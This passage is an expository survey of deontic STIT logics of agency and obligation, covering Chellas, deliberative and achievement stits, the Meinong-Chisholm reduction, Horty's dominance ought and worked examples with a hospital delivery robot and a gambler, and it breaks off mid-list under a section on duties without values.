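# Logics of agency, action and ought-to-do for artificial agents

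## What do these logics assume about choice, time and obligation?

Deontic logic studies obligation, permission and prohibition, including what follows from a duty and which duties are consistent with each other. It became a modern field in 1951, when the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright began to treat "it is obligatory that" much as modal logicians treat "it is necessary that". Logics of agency add an expression for what an agent brings about, so an obligation can specify who must act and what they must do. Philosophers developed many of these logics for human duties, and computer scientists have since adopted them for software agents and robots. For instance, *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) presents an algorithm that either proves a formula of such a logic or constructs a counterexample. Lyon and van Berkel use it to work out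 which duties an agent has in a given situation, whether a proposed choice complies with them, and whether the agent can still fulfil them all together.

The older kind of obligation operator, O, relies only on a ranking of states of affairs. Oφ is true when φ holds in all the best ones. "It ought to be that the patient has the medicine" can be true in this sense while nobody in particular has to fetch it. McNamara, in *Deontic Logic*, uses an example to show that rewording does not fix this. Jane Doe is a stranger to your family. She has a duty not to bring it about that your child is disciplined, and also a duty not to bring it about that your child is not disciplined, since neither is her business. Let p be "the child is disciplined". O¬p and Op together are conflicting duties, but Jane can easily keep both of hers. ¬Op and ¬O¬p together mean only that two obligations are absent, which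 is just as true of a single parent who may decide either way. The language cannot express Jane's duties because the "not" in them applies to her doing something, and it has no symbol for doing.

### The origin of "sees to it that"

Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces attempts to supply the missing symbol back to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something be so or not be so. In 1957 the Swedish logician Stig Kanger wrote obligations in the form "Ought(Y sees to it that F(X, Y))", but did not comment on the phrase "sees to it that". Brian Chellas gave the first explicit semantics in 1969, in which an agent sees to it that φ if φ holds in every world under the agent's control or responsive to the agent's action. Belnap objects that nobody made clear what the relation of control was, either in this proposal or in a decade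 of refinements to it.

Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff replaced the obscure relation with a tree of possible courses of events in which agents make choices. They published the idea in 1988 in *Seeing To it That* and abbreviated the phrase to "stit", which gave STIT logic its name. Belnap credits Franz von Kutschera with having stated nearly all the underlying ideas in 1986. *Facing the Future* (2001), by Belnap, Perloff and Ming Xu, collects the early papers and is the usual reference for the framework.

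### Moments, histories and choices

A STIT model starts from a set of moments, ordered by earlier and later. A moment is the state of the whole world at an instant, not a clock time. The order forms a tree that branches only towards the future, so each moment has one past and may have many futures. A history is a full path through the tree and represents a complete course of events.

Since the future is open, a sentence about tomorrow has no truth value at a moment alone. It is true or false at a moment on a history, written m/h. McNamara illustrates this with a sea battle. Four histories run through m, and the battle takes place on h1 and h2 only. "There will be a sea battle" is then true at m/h1 and m/h2 and false at m/h3 and m/h4. Two operators generalise over histories:

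- □φ (φ is settled) is true at m if φ is true on every history through m.
- ◇φ (φ is possible) is true at m if φ is true on at least one history through m.

At moment m, the battle is possible but not settled. One moment later, on the branch that h3 and h4 share, it is settled that no battle will happen.

A choice function represents what each agent can do. For each agent i and moment m, it divides all histories through m into non-overlapping choices. The choice that i makes at m on history h is the one containing h, written Choice(i, m, h). An agent who acts therefore rules out some futures without picking a single one. In Lyon and van Berkel's example, deciding to go to a concert excludes every future in which the agent stays at home, but leaves open whether friends come along. If one choice contains every history through m, the agent has no real choice. Belnap remarks that most of us may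 be in this position most of the time, and certainly are when asleep.

The model does not represent what the agent intends, or even that the agent deliberates. McNamara therefore suggests that "basic action" would be a better name than "choice". This omission is convenient when the agent is a machine, because modelling a robot requires only a division of the possible futures, not a theory of the robot's mind.

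Two conditions restrict the choices. One is *no choice between undivided histories*. Two histories are undivided at a moment m if they still share some later moment, and such histories must lie in the same choice for every agent. If a robot will reach a fork in the corridor in ten minutes, and the futures in which it goes left and right share the same moments until then, it can choose between them only at the fork. In *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, Rong and Ding (2025) state the condition for numbered steps: if two histories are still identical at step t+1, every agent did the same thing on both at step t.

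The other condition is *independence of agents*. For every way of picking one available choice per agent, at least one history must lie in all the choices picked. Belnap first called this "Something Happens". An agent therefore cannot remove another's option by a choice made at the same moment, but can do so by acting earlier.

### What it takes to see to something

The central operator is [i], and [i]φ means "agent i sees to it that φ". This formula is true at m/h if φ is true at m on every history in Choice(i, m, h), so the agent's choice guarantees φ whatever other agents and nature do. The operator is called the Chellas stit, or cstit, because it resembles Chellas's 1969 proposal.

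It has an odd consequence: if φ is settled, every agent sees to it that φ. By this definition a sleeping nurse sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4. The deliberative stit, which von Kutschera devised and John Horty found again independently, removes such cases by adding a negative condition, that φ must fail on some history through m. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) sets out, each operator is definable from the other with the help of □:

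- i deliberatively sees to it that φ if and only if [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ.
- [i]φ if and only if i deliberatively sees to it that φ, or □φ.

The Chellas stit, [i], and the deliberative stit validate different inferences. [i] carries over to logical consequences, so an agent who sees to it that an injured man has a bandage also sees to it that there is an injured man. Belnap thinks no sensible notion of agency should allow that inference. The deliberative stit blocks it by requiring a possible future in which φ fails, since the man's injury is already settled. But this requirement also means that nothing inevitable can be anyone's doing. McNamara objects that many philosophers hold free action to be compatible with determinism, and that a logic should not rule their view out by definition. Belnap and Perloff's original operator, the achievement stit, puts the choice in the past. It applies when φ holds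 now because an earlier choice of the agent guaranteed it, and φ might have been false now without that choice.

All three definitions require a guarantee, which McNamara thinks is too strict. In his example, a gunman aims at a victim, fires and hits, but a random gust of wind could have pushed the bullet aside. Because pulling the trigger did not guarantee the hit, the gunman did not see to it that the bullet struck, on any of the definitions. McNamara comments that this "smacks of getting away with murder". His objection seems right as an account of how people ordinarily judge blame, and it shows that "sees to it that" is a technical term here for ensuring. The strict reading is the useful one for stating what an agent can be sure to accomplish, but anyone who infers responsibility for harm directly from [i]φ will excuse too many agents.

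Independence implies that one agent can never deliberatively see to it that another deliberatively sees to something. Suppose i deliberatively sees to it that j deliberatively sees to it that φ. Take any history h′ through the moment. By independence, some history lies both in the choice i actually makes and in the choice of j that contains h′. On that history j sees to it that φ, so φ holds throughout that choice of j, including on h′. Since h′ was arbitrary, φ was already settled, so j did not deliberatively see to it. *In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff, 1993) proves the corresponding result for the achievement stit. Chellas found such a result bizarre, because people constantly say that one person sees to it that another does something. Belnap and Perloff reply that these everyday sentences mean something else. When Queen Anne, in *The Three Musketeers*, gets d'Artagnan to retrieve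 her diamonds, she sees to it that he has an obligation to retrieve them, but whether he does so is up to him. When Cardinal Richelieu gets a man to agree to spy on his wife, he sees to it that the man either agrees or goes back to his cell. The reply is convincing for orders and threats, and it also shows how much freedom the model grants every agent.

The same machinery extends to groups. The choice of a group G at m/h is the intersection of its members' choices, and [G]φ is true if φ holds on every history in that intersection. Independence ensures that every combination of members' choices is possible for the group. Because the intersection is contained in each member's choice, a group guarantees everything its members guarantee separately, and often more.

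### What an obligation can apply to

Belnap and Perloff hold that a duty must always be a duty *to see to something*. If a sentence about duty seems to have another form, they think one should look for the hidden agent. D'Artagnan's father says of an old yellow horse, "Never sell him." This tells d'Artagnan to see to it that he does not see to the sale, [d]¬[d]φ, which is how Belnap and Perloff define refraining. They need the extra layer because not doing something is usually not an act. In Belnap's example, you did not see to it last night that a sickle moon hung among the stars, and you did nothing to bring about that "failure" either. With the Chellas stit, ¬[i]φ and [i]¬[i]φ are equivalent, so the distinction between omitting and refraining disappears.

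McNamara doubts the thesis. People have duties to *be* a certain way, such as to be in the office at noon. Someone else can also fulfill your duty for you. If a friend takes your book back to the library, your obligation is met although you did not return the book. This is hard to explain if the duty was that *you* see to the return. The objection seems correct for many practical duties, and a designer who only wants the book back should not write the duty so that a particular agent must return it.

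Rong and Ding make two further assumptions. First, each agent has at least one permitted action at every moment. Second, what an agent ought to do at a moment is the same on every history through it, whatever anyone chooses at that moment, because the agent cannot yet tell those histories apart. On this view, an order like Queen Anne's changes what d'Artagnan ought to do only from the step after she gives it.

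The logics differ in how they derive an agent's duties from a ranking of histories. Some apply the ought-to-be operator O, which is evaluated over the best histories, to formulas of the form [i]φ. Others compare the agent's choices by dominance.

### The delivery example

A small model illustrates these definitions. At moment m, a hospital robot either fetches a patient's medicine or stays where it is, and a nurse either holds the storeroom door open or does not. The robot can deliver the medicine only if it goes and the door is open. Each of the four combinations leads to one history, and each history has a numerical value. *Session 10* (2019), a set of course notes on STIT and obligation, takes this way of valuing histories from Horty.

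| History | Robot | Nurse | Medicine delivered | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | fetches | holds the door | yes | 10 |
| h2 | fetches | does not hold it | no | 0 |
| h3 | stays | holds the door | no | 4 |
| h4 | stays | does not hold it | no | 4 |

The robot's choices are {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}, and the nurse's are {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}. Each of the robot's choices shares exactly one history with each of the nurse's, so independence holds. The four histories divide immediately after m, so neither agent chooses between undivided histories.

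The formula [robot]"fetches" is true on h1 and h2, because the robot's choice on either history is {h1, h2} and it fetches on both. The formula is false on h3 and h4, where the robot stays. Since there are histories through m on which the robot does not fetch, on h1 and h2 it also deliberatively sees to it that it fetches.

The formula [robot]"delivered" is false on h1 because the robot's choice there is again {h1, h2}, and on h2 the door is shut and no medicine arrives. It is false on h2 for the same reason, and on h3 and h4 because no medicine arrives on either. Even on h1, where the patient gets the medicine, the robot has not seen to its delivery, because its choice, like the gunman's shot, did not guarantee success.

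### Temporal operators and decision processes

The model so far covers a single moment of choice. To describe what comes later, logicians add operators that refer to discrete steps along one history. Xφ ("next") is true if φ holds at the following step. In Rong and Ding's version, φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step from now up to, but not including, that one. A borrower who must pay interest each year until repaying the loan has a duty of this form. Fφ ("eventually") means that φ holds now or at some later step, and Gφ ("always") means that it holds now and at every later step. The order of operators matters. [i]Xφ means that i's present choice guarantees φ at the next step, while X[i]φ means that i's choice at the next step will guarantee φ.

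Work on learning agents usually starts from a different model, the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a numerical reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the agent's action in each state, and a reinforcement learning agent tries to find, by trial and error, a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. An agent can return to a state but not to a moment, because each moment has a unique past. Turning the delivery example into an MDP for the robot would also require a probability that the nurse holds the door, which the STIT model does not need.

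## Is "the agent ought to do it" the same as "it ought to be that the agent does it"?

The most direct way to derive an agent's duties from a ranking of histories is to combine the two operators already defined, so that O[i]φ means that agent i ought to see to it that φ. Philosophers call this the Meinong-Chisholm reduction, after Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm. In 1964 Chisholm suggested defining "S ought to bring it about that p" as "It ought to be that S brings it about that p". *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of lecture slides from the EASSS summer school, expresses this as O applied to a Chellas stit formula.

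Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, stated the reduction precisely in order to reject it. The best histories through a moment are those with the highest numerical value, and Oφ requires φ to hold on all of them. If there is no highest value because every history has a better one, Oφ requires φ to hold on some history and on every history at least as good as that one.

Only histories that pass through the present moment count, so what ought to be changes as possibilities disappear. Suppose a man is due to fly to his aunt. The history on which he boards the plane has value 10, the one on which he stays at home and calls to say he isn't coming has value 4, and the one on which he neither boards nor calls has value 0. Before departure, it ought to be that he boards, and it is not true that he ought to call. Once he has missed the plane, only the other two histories remain, and it ought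 to be that he calls.

### Why the reduction was attractive

Bartha (2002) explains in a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic* that logicians already had a clear semantics for what ought to be. "Arthur ought to visit his mother" also seemed equivalent to "It ought to be that Arthur visits his mother". The combined formula O[i]φ, read as "it ought to be that i sees to φ", has a well-behaved logic. An agent never has a duty to see to φ and another to see to ¬φ, because φ and ¬φ cannot both hold on the best histories. If O[i]φ is true, i can see to φ, because i does so on the best histories, which pass through the present moment.

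The reduction also does not turn everything desirable into somebody's duty. In one of Horty's examples, Karen has $10,000 and wants a horse priced at $15,000. She can offer her $10,000, which the owner may accept or refuse, or she can see to it that she is $10,000 poorer by throwing the money away. On the best history the owner accepts, so it ought to be that Karen is $10,000 poorer. But O[Karen]"$10,000 poorer" is false, because her only action on that history is the offer, which does not guarantee that she parts with the money.

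### Geach's dancers and Harman's kiss

Peter Geach objected that the reduction gives duties to the wrong people. Necessarily, Fred dances with Ginger if and only if Ginger dances with Fred, so one ought to be the case exactly when the other ought to be. The reduction therefore implies that Fred ought to dance with Ginger exactly when Ginger ought to dance with Fred, even if only Fred promised a dance.

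Horty replies that the objection leaves out the agency operator. Let p be "Fred and Ginger dance together". [Fred]p and [Ginger]p are different claims, so O[Fred]p can be true while O[Ginger]p is false. In a review of Horty's book, McNamara finds this odd, because dancing together takes both partners, and if Ginger can refuse, no choice of Fred's guarantees the dance. In Horty's model, neither partner can see to it that they do not dance. Horty's answer still works as logic, since it shows that the equivalence does not follow. A more natural version would give each partner a duty to do their own part, such as offering a hand or taking it, and these duties are clearly not equivalent.

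A related objection, which Schroeder (2010) credits to Gilbert Harman in *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, uses the passive voice. "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" can be advice to Bill. "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" does not sound like advice to Bill, although "Bill kisses Lucy" and "Lucy is kissed by Bill" describe the same event. In the formal language, O[Bill]"they kiss" and O[Lucy]"they kiss" are again distinct, but Schroeder and the defenders of a single "ought" disagree about whether English sentences contain a hidden [Bill].

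### The gambling example

Horty's own objection holds even when the agent is included. In his example, an agent has 5 dollars and can keep or gamble them. Only money has value, and nobody knows the odds. The table also gives an altered version in which a winning gambler gets just the stake back.

| History | Agent | Result | Value, first version | Value, altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | gambles | wins | 10 | 5 |
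| g2 | gambles | loses | 0 | 0 |
| g3 | keeps the stake | no bet | 5 | 5 |

In the first version, g1 is the only best history. The agent's choice on g1 is {g1, g2}, and the agent gambles on both histories, so [i]"gambles" is true on g1. Therefore O[i]"gambles" is true, and by the reduction the agent ought to gamble. Hardly anyone would accept this, because with nothing known about the odds, there are reasons for each option and no duty either way. Bartha finds the result doubly strange because it holds whatever the odds are. Even if the chance of winning were one in a million, g1 would still be the best history.

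In the altered version, the best histories are g1 and g3, both worth 5. The agent gambles in one and not in the other, so neither O[i]"gambles" nor O[i]"does not gamble" is true. But gambling can now lose money and cannot make any, so the agent plainly ought not to gamble. The reduction therefore both assigns the agent a duty it does not have and misses one it does have.

Both errors arise because O depends only on the best histories, while an agent selects a choice, which usually also contains worse ones. The 0 on g2 therefore has no effect on the result. Horty's replacement, the dominance ought, compares whole choices. It yields no duty in the first version and a duty not to gamble in the altered one.

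The delivery example is structured like the first version, with staying (4) in place of keeping the stake and fetching (10 or 0) in place of gambling. The robot fetches on the best history, h1, so O[robot]"fetches" is true. This holds even if the nurse has never held the door. If delivery were worth only 4, the robot could gain nothing by fetching, but the reduction would still not imply that it ought to stay.

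Bartha objects that because Horty's theory is utilitarian, the value of a history should include everyone's welfare. If the agent wins 5 dollars, the bookmaker loses 5, so all three histories are equally good overall. Bartha adds that the example is easy to repair, for instance by replacing the bet with a decision about whether to allow research that might bring cheap energy or a nuclear disaster. The delivery example avoids the problem because no one profits when the medicine fails to arrive.

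### Is the ranking at fault, or the reduction?

Several critics think that Horty's argument refutes his definition of O but not the reduction. McNamara reports an objection from Sven Danielsson that very similar problems arise where nobody acts. Suppose a volcano's eruption would either enrich the soil (value 10) or bury a village (0), while life would go on as usual (5) if the volcano stayed quiet. By the best-histories definition, it ought to be that the volcano erupts. This is as hard to believe as the duty to gamble, even though the example doesn't reduce anyone's duties to what ought to be.

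McNamara's review traces the problem to the principle, which the definition makes valid, that whatever necessarily follows from something that ought to be also ought to be. It ought to be that the agent gambles and wins, which entails that the agent gambles, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. Philosophers have other reasons to doubt the principle. It implies that if a letter ought to be posted, it ought to be posted or burned. It also implies that if Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, then it ought to be that Smith has been robbed.

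Dropping the principle removes the unwanted duty, but a weaker logic cannot by itself yield the missing duty in the altered version. That requires a new definition of O, which can be built from material in Horty's book. Horty counts one proposition as better than another if each of its histories is at least as good as every history of the other, and the converse does not hold. Suppose that φ ought to be when φ is better than ¬φ in this sense. In the first version, "gambles and wins" has the value 10 and its negation has the values 0 and 5, so it ought to be that the agent gambles and wins. Gambling has the values 10 and 0 and keeping the stake has the value 5, so neither ought to be. In the altered version, keeping the stake has the value 5 and gambling has the values 5 and 0, so it ought to be that the agent keeps the stake. These verdicts are right, and the duty still has the form O[i]φ.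 The critics are therefore correct about the gambling example, but it refutes only the best-histories definition.

The reduction has a more serious problem when a second agent's choices affect the values. Suppose the robot has two choices. The first is worth 6 if the nurse helps and 2 if not, and the second is worth 5 and 1. The first choice is better whatever the nurse does. The new definition misses this because the first choice's worst value, 2, is less than the second's best, 5. The EASSS slides use a case of this kind to reject the corresponding comparison between choices. The right comparison holds the nurse's choice fixed while varying the robot's, which requires knowing whose duty is in question. An impersonal O applies to a set of histories, which doesn't specify whose duty it is.

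Jacob Ross (2010), in *The irreducibility of personal obligation*, also argues from cases with several agents, and concludes in *Personal and impersonal obligation* that any related reduction will fail. Schroeder gives an example of John Broome's. Father Murphy has a duty to baptise everyone in the parish who needs it, including Colleen. It is in Colleen's interest to be baptised by the holiest priest available, Father O'Grady, so she ought to see to it that Murphy does not baptise her. If both duties are about what ought to be, then two incompatible things ought to be. This case helps Horty less than it seems to, because his dominance ought also excludes such conflicts between agents. Independence requires this, because if Murphy could guarantee the baptism and Colleen could guarantee its absence, some history would contain both, which is impossible.

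McNamara also objects that O implies possibility, whereas what ought to be, in the sense of what would be ideal, may no longer be possible. For example, it is now settled that some children will die of starvation, yet this ought not to be. The objection counts more against the reduction than for it, because if O does not imply possibility, O[i]φ no longer implies that i is able to see to φ, and the reduction loses one of its main attractions.

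### McNamara's personal obligations

McNamara (2004), in *Agential obligation as non-agential personal obligation plus agency*, keeps the two-part form of the reduction but replaces both parts. He replaces the impersonal O with an operator OB, where OBp means that a particular person, John Doe, has an obligation to be such that p. He replaces [i] with a weaker operator BA, "Doe brings it about that", which allows Doe to bring it about that p without bringing about everything that p entails. Doe's duty to bring it about that p is then OB BA p.

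OB expresses an obligation that belongs to a particular person but does not require that person to act, so it suits duties that someone else can fulfil, like returning the library book. In an example McNamara takes from Christen Krogh and Henning Herrestad, a manager has an obligation that the board receive the company's financial statement every month, and a zealous assistant sends it without asking. The obligation is the manager's because the manager may have to answer for it if the statement does not arrive. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) similarly distinguishes what ought to be the case for an agent from the stronger claim that the agent ought to see to it.

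McNamara remarks that Horty's objections do not readily apply to this strategy, and the definition of OB shows why. In the simplest version of the system, a constant d stands for "all the demands on Doe are met". OBp is true if p holds in every world that is consistent with Doe's present abilities and in which d is true. This definition does not depend on which history is best, so Doe has no duty to gamble unless someone demands it.

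This avoids the example but doesn't solve the underlying problem. In the altered version, the duty not to gamble should follow from the payoffs alone, but in McNamara's system it has to be among the demands from the start. This is acceptable in a theory of duties that come from promises, jobs or laws, but a designer who has only the values of outcomes still needs a way to derive the demands from them.

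### One "ought" or two?

A separate dispute concerns the English word "ought". Schroeder describes Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, his job and his health insurance and now has kidney disease. Larry ought to win the lottery, in the sense that he deserves to. But if Larry asks what he ought to do, "win the lottery" is no answer. Schroeder calls the first sense evaluative and the second deliberative. The deliberative "ought" settles what to advise and ends deliberation. It is closer to obligation than the evaluative "ought" is, and it implies that the person is able to act and is accountable for not acting.

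Someone who accepts the reduction can try to explain the difference by positing a hidden operator, [Larry], in "Larry wins the lottery". Schroeder replies that this operator should then also be available in "It ought to be that Larry wins the lottery", which is never advice to Larry. Passive sentences raise the same problem. Bill is the agent in both "Bill kisses Lucy" and "Lucy is kissed by Bill", so a hidden [Bill] should fit both. Schroeder concludes that the deliberative "ought" works like "wants" rather than "seems". "Bill seems to kiss Lucy" and "Lucy seems to be kissed by Bill" are equivalent, but Bill may want to kiss Lucy without Lucy wanting to be kissed by him. On this view, the deliberative "ought" relates an agent to an action, which brings it closer to logics that attach obligations to named actions.

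Finlay and Snedegar (2023), in *One Ought Too Many*, defend a single "ought" that always applies to a proposition and compares it with a set of alternatives. If the alternatives are that Tom or Jack kisses Lucy, "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" ranks possible kissers. If they are that Bill kisses Mary or shakes Lucy's hand, the same sentence ranks things Bill can do, and only then is it advice to him. The passive, "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill", suggests the first set because adding "by Bill" draws attention to who does the kissing. But Finlay and Snedegar also imagine a game-show host announcing, "Lucy ought to be kissed by... Bill!" The host is using the passive to tell Bill what to do, which Schroeder's view implies can never happen. One invented example is not much evidence, but it is enough to make his claim look too strong.

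Whether the agent ought to gamble does not follow from either side's account of "ought". For Finlay and Snedegar, advice compares options within the agent's power, and "gamble and win" is not one of them, so the 10 on the best history does not make gambling the right choice. They leave open how to rank an option with an uncertain result, noting only that "best" seems to depend here on the available information. Schroeder also gives no ranking for his deliberative "ought". Philosophers who believe in only one "ought" can agree with Horty about the gamble, and believing in two does not supply a method for comparing the agent's choices.

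## How can comparing an agent's choices yield its obligations?

Horty's dominance ought, written ⊙[i]φ, uses the same numerical values of histories as the reduction but ranks the agent's choices. Agent i ought to see to it that φ if all of i's best choices guarantee φ. The symbols ⊙ and [i] form a single operator, so ⊙ applies only to what an agent sees to.

### Comparing choices state by state

To compare choices, Horty first compares sets of histories. For two sets X and Y, X ≤ Y if every history in Y is worth at least as much as every history in X. This test can be too strict when applied directly to choices. For example, the robot's option worth 6 or 2 is better than its option worth 5 or 1 whatever the nurse does, but the test doesn't rank it higher because 2 is less than 5.

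Horty therefore compares the choices separately in each background state, that is, for each combination of choices by the other agents. If K is a choice of agent i and S is a background state, K ∩ S contains the histories on which i chooses K and the others choose as in S. Independence of agents ensures that this set is never empty. The definitions are:

- K′ weakly dominates K if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S in every background state S.
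- K′ strictly dominates K if K′ weakly dominates K and K does not weakly dominate K′.
- A choice is optimal if no other choice strictly dominates it.

The robot's first choice strictly dominates its second, since 5 ≤ 6 when the nurse helps and 1 ≤ 2 when the nurse does not.

If the agent has finitely many choices, ⊙[i]φ is true at m/h when φ is true at m on every history in every optimal choice of i. Horty proved that at least one optimal choice then always exists, and *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) relies on this theorem. Strict dominance has no cycles, so an agent who keeps switching to a dominating choice must eventually reach one that no other choice dominates.

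With infinitely many choices there may be no optimal one. Suppose an agent can name any whole number and will receive that many dollars. Every choice is worse than the next, so the condition for ⊙[i]φ would hold trivially for every φ. The general definition, which both EASSS and *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) give, avoids this. It makes ⊙[i]φ true if, for every choice K that does not guarantee φ, there is a choice K′ such that:

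1. K′ strictly dominates K,
2. K′ guarantees φ, and
3. every choice that weakly dominates K′ also guarantees φ.

The agent then ought to name a number above 1,000, because 1,001 and every better choice are above 1,000. It has no duty to name an even number, since for every even number there is a better odd one.

Comparing choices within a background state requires assuming that the other agents would have chosen the same if this agent had chosen differently. This assumption goes beyond independence, which requires only that every combination of choices be possible. It is plausible for choices made at the same moment, when no agent can react to another. It would be wrong for a nurse who waits to see what the robot does, but that nurse chooses at a later moment, and later choices are not part of the background state.

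### The gamble and the delivery

The gambler is the only agent in Horty's example, so there is one background state, which contains every history. In the first version, keeping the stake yields 5, while gambling yields 10 or 0, so neither choice dominates the other. Both are optimal, and the gambler has no duty to gamble or to refrain. In the altered version, gambling yields at most 5 and may yield 0, so keeping the stake strictly dominates it, and the gambler ought not to gamble.

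The delivery example has two background states for the robot, which are the columns of this table.

| Robot's choice | Nurse holds the door | Nurse does not hold it |
|---|---|---|
| fetches | 10 | 0 |
| stays | 4 | 4 |

Fetching is better in the first column and staying is better in the second. Neither choice dominates the other, so both are optimal, and the robot has neither a duty to fetch the medicine nor a duty to stay.

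The nurse, however, does have a duty. The nurse's background states are the robot's choices, shown in the rows. If the robot fetches, holding the door is worth 10 and not holding it is worth 0. If the robot stays, both are worth 4. Holding the door strictly dominates not holding it, so the nurse ought to hold it.

Although a dutiful nurse will be at the door, the dominance ought does not imply that the robot ought to fetch, because it gives full weight to background states in which other agents neglect their duties. Horty's conditional ought, ⊙([i]φ / ψ), means that i ought to see to φ under the condition ψ, and it compares choices only on the histories where ψ holds. Under the condition that the nurse holds the door, only the first column is left and the robot ought to fetch, but someone still has to decide whether the robot may rely on that condition.

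### Which inferences hold?

Lyon (2021), in *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications*, gives a full set of axioms for this kind of obligation. The following principles, all either axioms or consequences of them, hold in every model:

- ⊙[i](φ → ψ) → (⊙[i]φ → ⊙[i]ψ). Duties carry over to their logical consequences, and separate duties combine into a duty to fulfil them all.
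- □φ → ⊙[i]φ. Every agent ought to see to whatever is settled.
- ⊙[i]φ → ¬⊙[i]¬φ. No agent has contradictory duties.
- ◇⊙[i]φ → □⊙[i]φ. A duty at a moment is the same on every history through it.
- ⊙[i]φ → ◇[i]φ. If i ought to see to φ, i can see to φ.

The second principle is as odd as saying that the sleeping nurse sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4, and it can be fixed in the same way. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) defines a deliberative ought, which adds the condition that φ is not settled. That condition also removes the supposed duty to see to it that Smith has been robbed. The letter example remains a problem, because an agent who ought to see to it that a letter is posted still ought to see to it that it is posted or burned. Horty thus keeps the principle that McNamara blames for the duty to gamble. The principle causes no problem in the gambling case,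 because no choice guarantees "gambles and wins", so there is no duty to gamble and win from which a duty to gamble could follow.

"Ought" implies "can" here. If the choices are finite, an optimal one always exists, and if ⊙[i]φ is true, φ holds throughout that choice, so i sees to φ on each history in it. If the choices are infinite, the general definition requires that whenever some choice does not guarantee φ, another does. "Can" means only that such a choice is available, and the agent may not know which one it is.

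The same argument applies to all of an agent's duties at once, since any optimal choice fulfils every one of them. Lyon and van Berkel illustrate the consequence with Yara, who has promised to return Kai's hammer before noon and to collect a package for Lisa from a post office that closes at noon. She cannot do both. In the logic, these obligations and her inability to meet both lead to a contradiction. This usefully warns whoever wrote down the duties that they conflict, but it describes Yara's situation poorly, because she has made both promises and must break one. A logic that accepted both obligations would have to stop combining duties or give up "ought implies can".

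Some tempting inferences fail:

- O[i]φ → ⊙[i]φ fails in the first gambling version, and ⊙[i]φ → O[i]φ fails in the altered one.
- ⊙[i]φ ∧ □(ψ → φ) → ⊙[i]ψ fails because a sufficient means need not be obligatory. Walking would get Yara to Kai's before noon, but she may take the bus. If walking were the only way to arrive in time, she would have a duty to walk.
- ⊙[i](φ ∨ ψ) → (⊙[i]φ ∨ ⊙[i]ψ) fails for a similar reason. If walking and taking the bus are equally good and are the only ways to arrive in time, Yara ought to do one or the other, but there is neither a duty to walk nor a duty to take the bus.

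### Risk and probability

Dominance requires one choice to be at least as good as another whatever the other agents do, and few risky decisions meet this test. Even if the nurse has held the door on 99 of the last 100 occasions, the robot has no duty by this test to fetch the medicine, just as it would have none if the nurse had never held it.

Adding probabilities can settle the choice. If the nurse holds the door with probability p, fetching has an expected value of 10p and staying has a value of 4, so fetching is better whenever p is above 0.4. A cautious rule that compares only the worst results would have the robot stay, since 4 is better than 0. Both rules can therefore rank choices when neither dominates, though they may rank them differently. When one choice does dominate, expected value also favors it, provided that every background state has some probability and the agent's choice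 does not affect these probabilities. The cautious rule may not. If fetching were worth 10 or 4, it would dominate staying, but the rule would rank the two equally because their worst results are the same. The cautious rule should therefore apply only where neither choice dominates the other, so that it too preserves the obligations that follow from dominance.

Dominance leaves some choices undecided, but it has the advantage of using only the order of the values, not their size. If delivery were worth 100 instead of 10, every dominance duty in the example would stay the same, but the probability at which fetching becomes better would drop from 0.4 to 0.04. A designer who is sure that delivery is better than staying, but not how much better, can rely on the dominance verdicts and should be wary of verdicts that depend on the size of the values.

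The exclusion of chance events is harder to defend. Background states consist only of agents' choices. Suppose the robot's first choice yields 6 or 2 and its second yields 5 or 1, depending on whether a lift is working instead of on what a nurse does. There is now only one background state, and because 5 is more than 2, neither choice dominates. The duty disappears, even though the first choice is still better whether or not the lift works. The obvious repair is to treat the lift as if it were another agent, so that "working" and "not working" become background states.

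This repair works only if the chance event occurs whatever the agent does. If a coin is tossed only when somebody bets, there is no result to hold fixed when considering what would have happened without the bet. The model must then assign probabilities to the results within the choice to bet.

Probabilities are easier to justify for coins and dice than for a nurse's free decision. A theory that allows only the chances of well-understood random devices leaves the delivery example unresolved, while one that also allows estimates from past behaviour makes the robot's duty depend on its evidence. Precise values are not always necessary. If delivery is worth between 9 and 11 and the chance of an open door is one half, fetching has an expected value of at least 4.5, which is more than 4.

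In some games the best choice is to act at random. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins a dollar if the sides match and loses a dollar if they don't. Neither heads nor tails dominates. In game theory, the first player's best strategy is to pick a side by a fair toss, which gives an expected result of zero whatever the opponent does, while an opponent can exploit any other pattern. To express this as an obligation, the model must include "toss for it" as a third choice and compare choices by their lowest expected value. Dominance would still not single out a choice, because a toss can always turn out badly.

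### Duties without values

In a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, Bartha questions Horty's practice of giving each history a single value shared by all agents. This suits utilitarian theories, but theories that derive morality from an agreement between people with different interests need a separate ranking for each agent, which may leave some histories unranked. Bartha sees a natural way to model such theories in the same framework, and the definition of dominance does need only a ranking.

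But some duties do not come from anyone's ranking of outcomes. In an example from Lyon and van Berkel, Jade and Kai are cycling towards each other on a two-lane road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they collide. If values measure safety, neither of Jade's choices dominates the other, so comparing them gives Jade no duty. Yet in the example, UK traffic law obliges both cyclists to keep left.

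The logic in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* therefore does without values. Van Berkel and Lyon argue that moral problems mostly resist quantification, and that every available way of assigning utilities brings puzzles of its own. In their models, some choices are simply marked as ideal, subject to three conditions:

- At every moment, each agent has at least one ideal choice.
- A choice is ideal as a whole, so it never contains both ideal and non-ideal histories.
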